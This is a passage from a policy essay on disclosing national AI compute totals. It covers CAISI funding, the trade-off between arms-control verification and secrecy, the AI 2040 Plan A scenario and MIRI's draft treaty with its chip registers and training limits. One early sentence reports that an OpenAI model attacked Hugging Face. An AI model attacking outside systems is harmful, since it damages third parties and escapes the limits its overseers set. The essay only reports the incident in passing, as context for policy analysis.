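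Funding for testing was slower to change. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill to give the office a permanent legal basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would double the office's funding to $20 million a year if Congress passed it and appropriated the money.

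In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The next day the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the incident underlined the urgency of CAISI's work and that the office would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. The disclosure gave him a better argument for a figure he already had in mind. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that he had proposed $100 million in an amendment at the June meeting, then withdrawn it because nobody yet knew what the office would need.

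The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported the same day that a far larger sum was going to a programme to apply AI to science, at a time when total federal research funding was due to fall. The programme would promote the use of AI, although the attack had strengthened the case for testing it.

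In June, the month of the struggle over Mythos and Fable, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer gives no reason for the order, and officials may simply have wanted tighter control of an office they distrusted. Congress was considering a larger budget for CAISI just as lawmakers lost access to the office's published results.

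## Public, confidential and treaty-based disclosure of AI totals

CAISI could no longer publish its assessments of AI models, but officials could presumably still read them. Governments that agreed to disclose AI totals would also have to decide who sees the figures, how exact they are and whether any limits come with them.

| Form | Who learns what | Whose spending could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
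| Exact public figures | Rivals, allies and voters learn the total | A rival's, up or down, depending on what it had assumed; the declaring state's own, up if it ranks low | Weak. Specialists already knew the American warhead total almost exactly, and Britain's low share of compute preceded both promises and cuts |
| Public ranges | The same audiences learn a minimum and a maximum | A rival's, down if it had planned for more than the maximum | Mostly theory. Britain publishes a ceiling for its warheads, with no clear effect on rivals |
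| Confidential exchange | Rival governments learn each other's totals, while voters and most legislators do not | A rival's, down if it believes the figures and had feared worse | Moderate. American warhead cuts continued while Russia's declared total rose, but that exchange came with limits |
| Aggregates from a neutral body | Everyone learns a combined total, but not directly who holds what | Possibly that of governments whose own stock is growing more slowly, up | Very weak. A British minister cited a similar private estimate for a plan that partly repeated old promises |
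| Declarations tied to agreed limits | Members learn what the others hold and how much they may add | Members', down for whatever the treaty limits and perhaps up for substitutes | Strongest. Naval treaties between the world wars, and New START |

Declaring a range could lead to more spending than declaring an exact figure would. Suppose a government holds 3 million H100-equivalents and declares between 2 and 4 million. A rival that plans for the worst case will prepare for 4 million, while a cautious ally will count on only 2 million. Both would spend less if they knew the true figure. The range would still reduce the rival's spending, compared with no disclosure, if the rival had previously feared 5 million.

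Combined totals conceal less than they seem to when a few countries hold most of the chips. If a neutral body announced that the United States and China together had 15 million H100-equivalents, the United States could subtract its own 12 million and learn that China had 3 million. China could work out the US total in the same way. The combined total would hide the split only from outsiders, which might suit two governments that worry about public pressure. A world total would conceal more, because each government would still have to guess how the rest was divided among other countries.

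Like public disclosure, a confidential exchange gives the rival the figures, but it keeps them from voters and lobbyists who might use them to demand more spending. However, a government couldn't then quote a reassuring figure to its own hawks. Eisenhower had this problem with the secret U-2 photographs.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

If arms races waste money on both sides, rivals should often be able to agree to spend less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also show its rival how to attack or outbuild it. On this account, the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could address that fear by allowing enough inspection of its territory.

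In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other watches it. In an invented example that ignores the discounting of future gains, keeping the agreement is worth 20 more to the first state than having no agreement. Trying to arm in secret reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, which would be worth 100 more than having no agreement. Cheating therefore brings an expected gain of 9, but the state loses the 20 if its rival catches it or if it succeeds, since the model assumes that finished weapons can't stay hidden. The state will comply if the rival has at least a 39 percent chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt. If the chance of success rises to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the rival needs a 94 percent chance of detecting one.

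Satellites and spies may detect cheating often enough to ensure compliance. If they don't, the state being monitored has to accept inspections, and each increase in openness may give its rival more of an advantage in a conflict. If compliance requires a 39 percent detection rate, but at any rate above 30 percent the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, no agreement can work. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

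Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had grounds to refuse. American officials took his refusal as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

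The naval powers between the world wars agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed the inspections that such limits would have required. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers worried about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany, and the phrase "disclosing the nakedness of the land" appears in one document. A government that had promised AI compute to its allies might have the same reason to hide a low total, and an ally that discovered the shortfall might spend more on its own compute.

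In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators found a less intrusive method. They confined inspections to one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

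The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake but doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because governments won't accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

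### What visible data centres leave hidden

Large AI data centres are easier to monitor than missile factories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that monitoring the largest sites would therefore reveal nothing new to an adversary. Both works advocate international agreements, which could bias them towards optimism about monitoring.

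Other governments would learn more from a national total than these arguments suggest. Zakaria's range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, would be narrower if visible buildings were enough to reveal the total. A satellite can show a site's cooling equipment and power lines, but not how many of its chips are old, whether the owner has filled the building or who rents the machines. Intelligence services may have narrowed the range, but an exact and credible declaration could still surprise them.

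A surprising total would not necessarily help rivals attack. They could not choose targets from a single figure, but they could from a list of sites and the chips at each. A low total might instead help a rival by showing that export controls were working and that tighter ones might work better. Fear of controls seems to have been one reason China stopped reporting its supercomputers to the TOP500. The danger that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore depends mainly on how much detail accompanies the total, and for a country that imports its chips, the most likely attack is economic.

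Inspecting what the chips are doing would be riskier still. *The Manhattan Trap* summarises Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) as arguing that arms control agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses are most likely when the military uses are easy to tell apart from the civilian ones and the technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but that states could control projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It suggests keeping the chips for such projects away from those that run military systems, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

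Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments could make verification about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons, but only with substantial preparation, including ways to check hardware without exposing private data. His conclusion applies to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and methods that need fewer chips would make verification harder.

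### Open research in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends much more openness than disclosing a national total would provide. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and can each verify what the other is doing. Under its preferred arrangement, the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of the leading AI developers. The trained models and some of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres.

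According to the plan, publishing algorithmic discoveries would weaken the incentive to race. A company that finds a better algorithm can currently keep it secret and gain an advantage over its competitors. If everyone could read about the algorithm immediately, the company would have less reason to fund the research or take safety risks to discover it first.

That argument is about companies and research secrets, and it doesn't show that governments would spend less after publishing their compute totals. It might even imply that they would spend more. If every country had the same algorithms, a country's advantage would depend more on its chips, and a government that wanted to lead would have more reason to buy them. The plan is also meant to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, which would make compute more important.

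The incentive to do secret research might not disappear either. By the plan's very rough estimate, about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under its preferred arrangement, compared with 14 percent under the strictest secrecy it considers. The third that stayed secret could still be worth racing for. A company might also profit from being first to use an idea that others could soon copy.

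In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the plan welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but doubts that the two governments would accept the rest of the plan. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that openness exposed the disagreement but provided no procedure for settling it. A defender of the scenario concedes that the plan has little structure here but maintains that it would still improve on the present situation.

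The critic also doubts that China would think it needed the agreement. The critic puts the US lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The reply is that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so if China caught up, the United States might want one more than China does. Published totals could influence how each country judges its need for an agreement. For example, a Chinese official who saw only the gap in compute might want one more than an official who saw only the gap in capability.

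Another objection closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's argument. Plan A would leave each country able to destroy the other's AI chips, with each expecting the other to retaliate. The critic argues that if China's economy depended less on those chips, China might gain from mutual destruction, so American leaders would refuse the arrangement. Comparing compute totals would make such a difference in dependence easier to see.

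The critic's third complaint is that governments could monitor almost everything people do with AI, because the plan allows only a small share of the world's chips to run without keeping records of users' requests. The reply is that shutting down large-scale AI development might carry less risk of surveillance, but the scenario's other alternatives would carry more, and the plan could work with more privacy.

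### The MIRI draft and its limits

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Their draft agreement would restrict AI research, whereas Plan A would publish it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

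Members would have to declare every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips would count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together. The threshold would apply to memory as well as speed, so an owner could not avoid declaring a cluster by using slow chips with a lot of memory.

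Each member would submit its first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. A technical body would receive the registers and pass them in full to the American and Chinese governments. This would be a confidential exchange, unlike a scheme in which a neutral body releases only totals. Declared sites would have to be few enough for inspectors to monitor.

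A compute total compiled from these registers would be much better than any now available, but the registers would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because members could more easily disable them if a member broke the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this vulnerability is also a reason for a government to refuse to concentrate its chips.

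The draft limits the size of training runs, not the number of chips a country may hold. Runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. At the speeds the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in less than three hours. DeepSeek used three times the upper limit to train V3, one of its 2024 models.

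Limits matter because planners have to budget for a rival's future strength, and a declared total covers only its present strength. Take the state from the earlier example, which spends 10 plus 0.3 times its rival's strength. If the rival declares a strength of 60 but could reach 140 before new data centres are ready, a worst-case planner prepares for 140 and spends 52. If both states accept a limit of 80 and can verify it, the planner prepares for 80 and spends 34, even though the rival still declares 60.

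Coe and Vaynman report that under the naval treaties, the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, though they went on building other weapons. A limit on AI might likewise move money to whatever it didn't cover. Scher and colleagues try to prevent one such shift by restricting research on better algorithms, since a developer who can't use more compute would otherwise try to get more out of each chip.

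Under MIRI's draft, a government would have little reason to match a rival's ch*count* for training, because both countries could already reach the legal limit within hours. It might still want more chips to run permitted models, which could bring large economic benefits, or to hold in reserve in case the agreement collapsed, since the country with more chips could then resume training on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a quick breakout is possible because the chips would still exist. The draft would therefore probably reduce spending on frontier training more reliably than spending on compute as a whole.

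Members could also worry about countries outside the agreement. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could limit those countries' AI development. That would require the main suppliers to join, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

They propose smaller steps that would lead to it. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering capabilities, hardware, and the locations and capacities of the data centres. Until limits followed, each government would have better figures for its rival's present strength but no assurance about the future. Britain was in a similar position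 after the German declaration of 1909.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which could provide a channel for exchanging AI totals. An agreement in principle to share these figures would not guarantee an exchange. Britain and Germany agreed in principle in 1911 to share information about their warships, but no exchange followed.

### False, missing and outdated declarations

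Limits also give states more reason to hide chips than to exaggerate their totals. Without a limit, a weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter a rival or impress its allies, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Inspectors can disprove an exaggerated total by asking to see the chips, but it is much harder for them to rule out hidden ones.

Scher and colleagues would check declarations against manufacturers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview people who build and run data centres. These methods work best for large sites. They would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years. Because large sites hold most of the chips, an early total could be nearly right even if it missed most of the owners.

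Smuggling is a more serious problem, because smuggled chips may not appear in the records of the country that has them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The higher figure would be more than a third of Zakaria's central estimate for all Chinese compute. Chips that companies rent abroad could also appear in two countries' totals, or in neither, unless the governments agreed on who should declare them.

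Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspected another of hiding chips could ask for an inspection at short notice. The draft takes this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no country has ever carried out such an inspection, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Each inspection would need the consensus approval of a council that at first consists of only the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by protecting whistleblowers, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend when its rival refused an inspection.

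Even an honest and complete total would soon be out of date. If a country's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, the country would have 27 percent more than it last reported by the end of the 90 days that the MIRI draft allows between updates. After six months, the interval in the START treaties, it would have 61 percent more. With the annual reports in MIRI's earlier stage, the last total would understate the country's compute by more than half just before the next report.

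Better algorithms make old figures even more misleading. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a country's compute stock also grew 2.6-fold that year, the country could do work that would previously have required almost eight times its original compute. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, after which the American and Chinese governments would have to approve the change.

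A declaration could cover chips on order and data centres under construction as well as installed chips. The MIRI draft would provide some of this information, since members would monitor chip factories and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. That notice would give an inspector enough time to watch a delivery, but a finance ministry would need the figures a year or more ahead.
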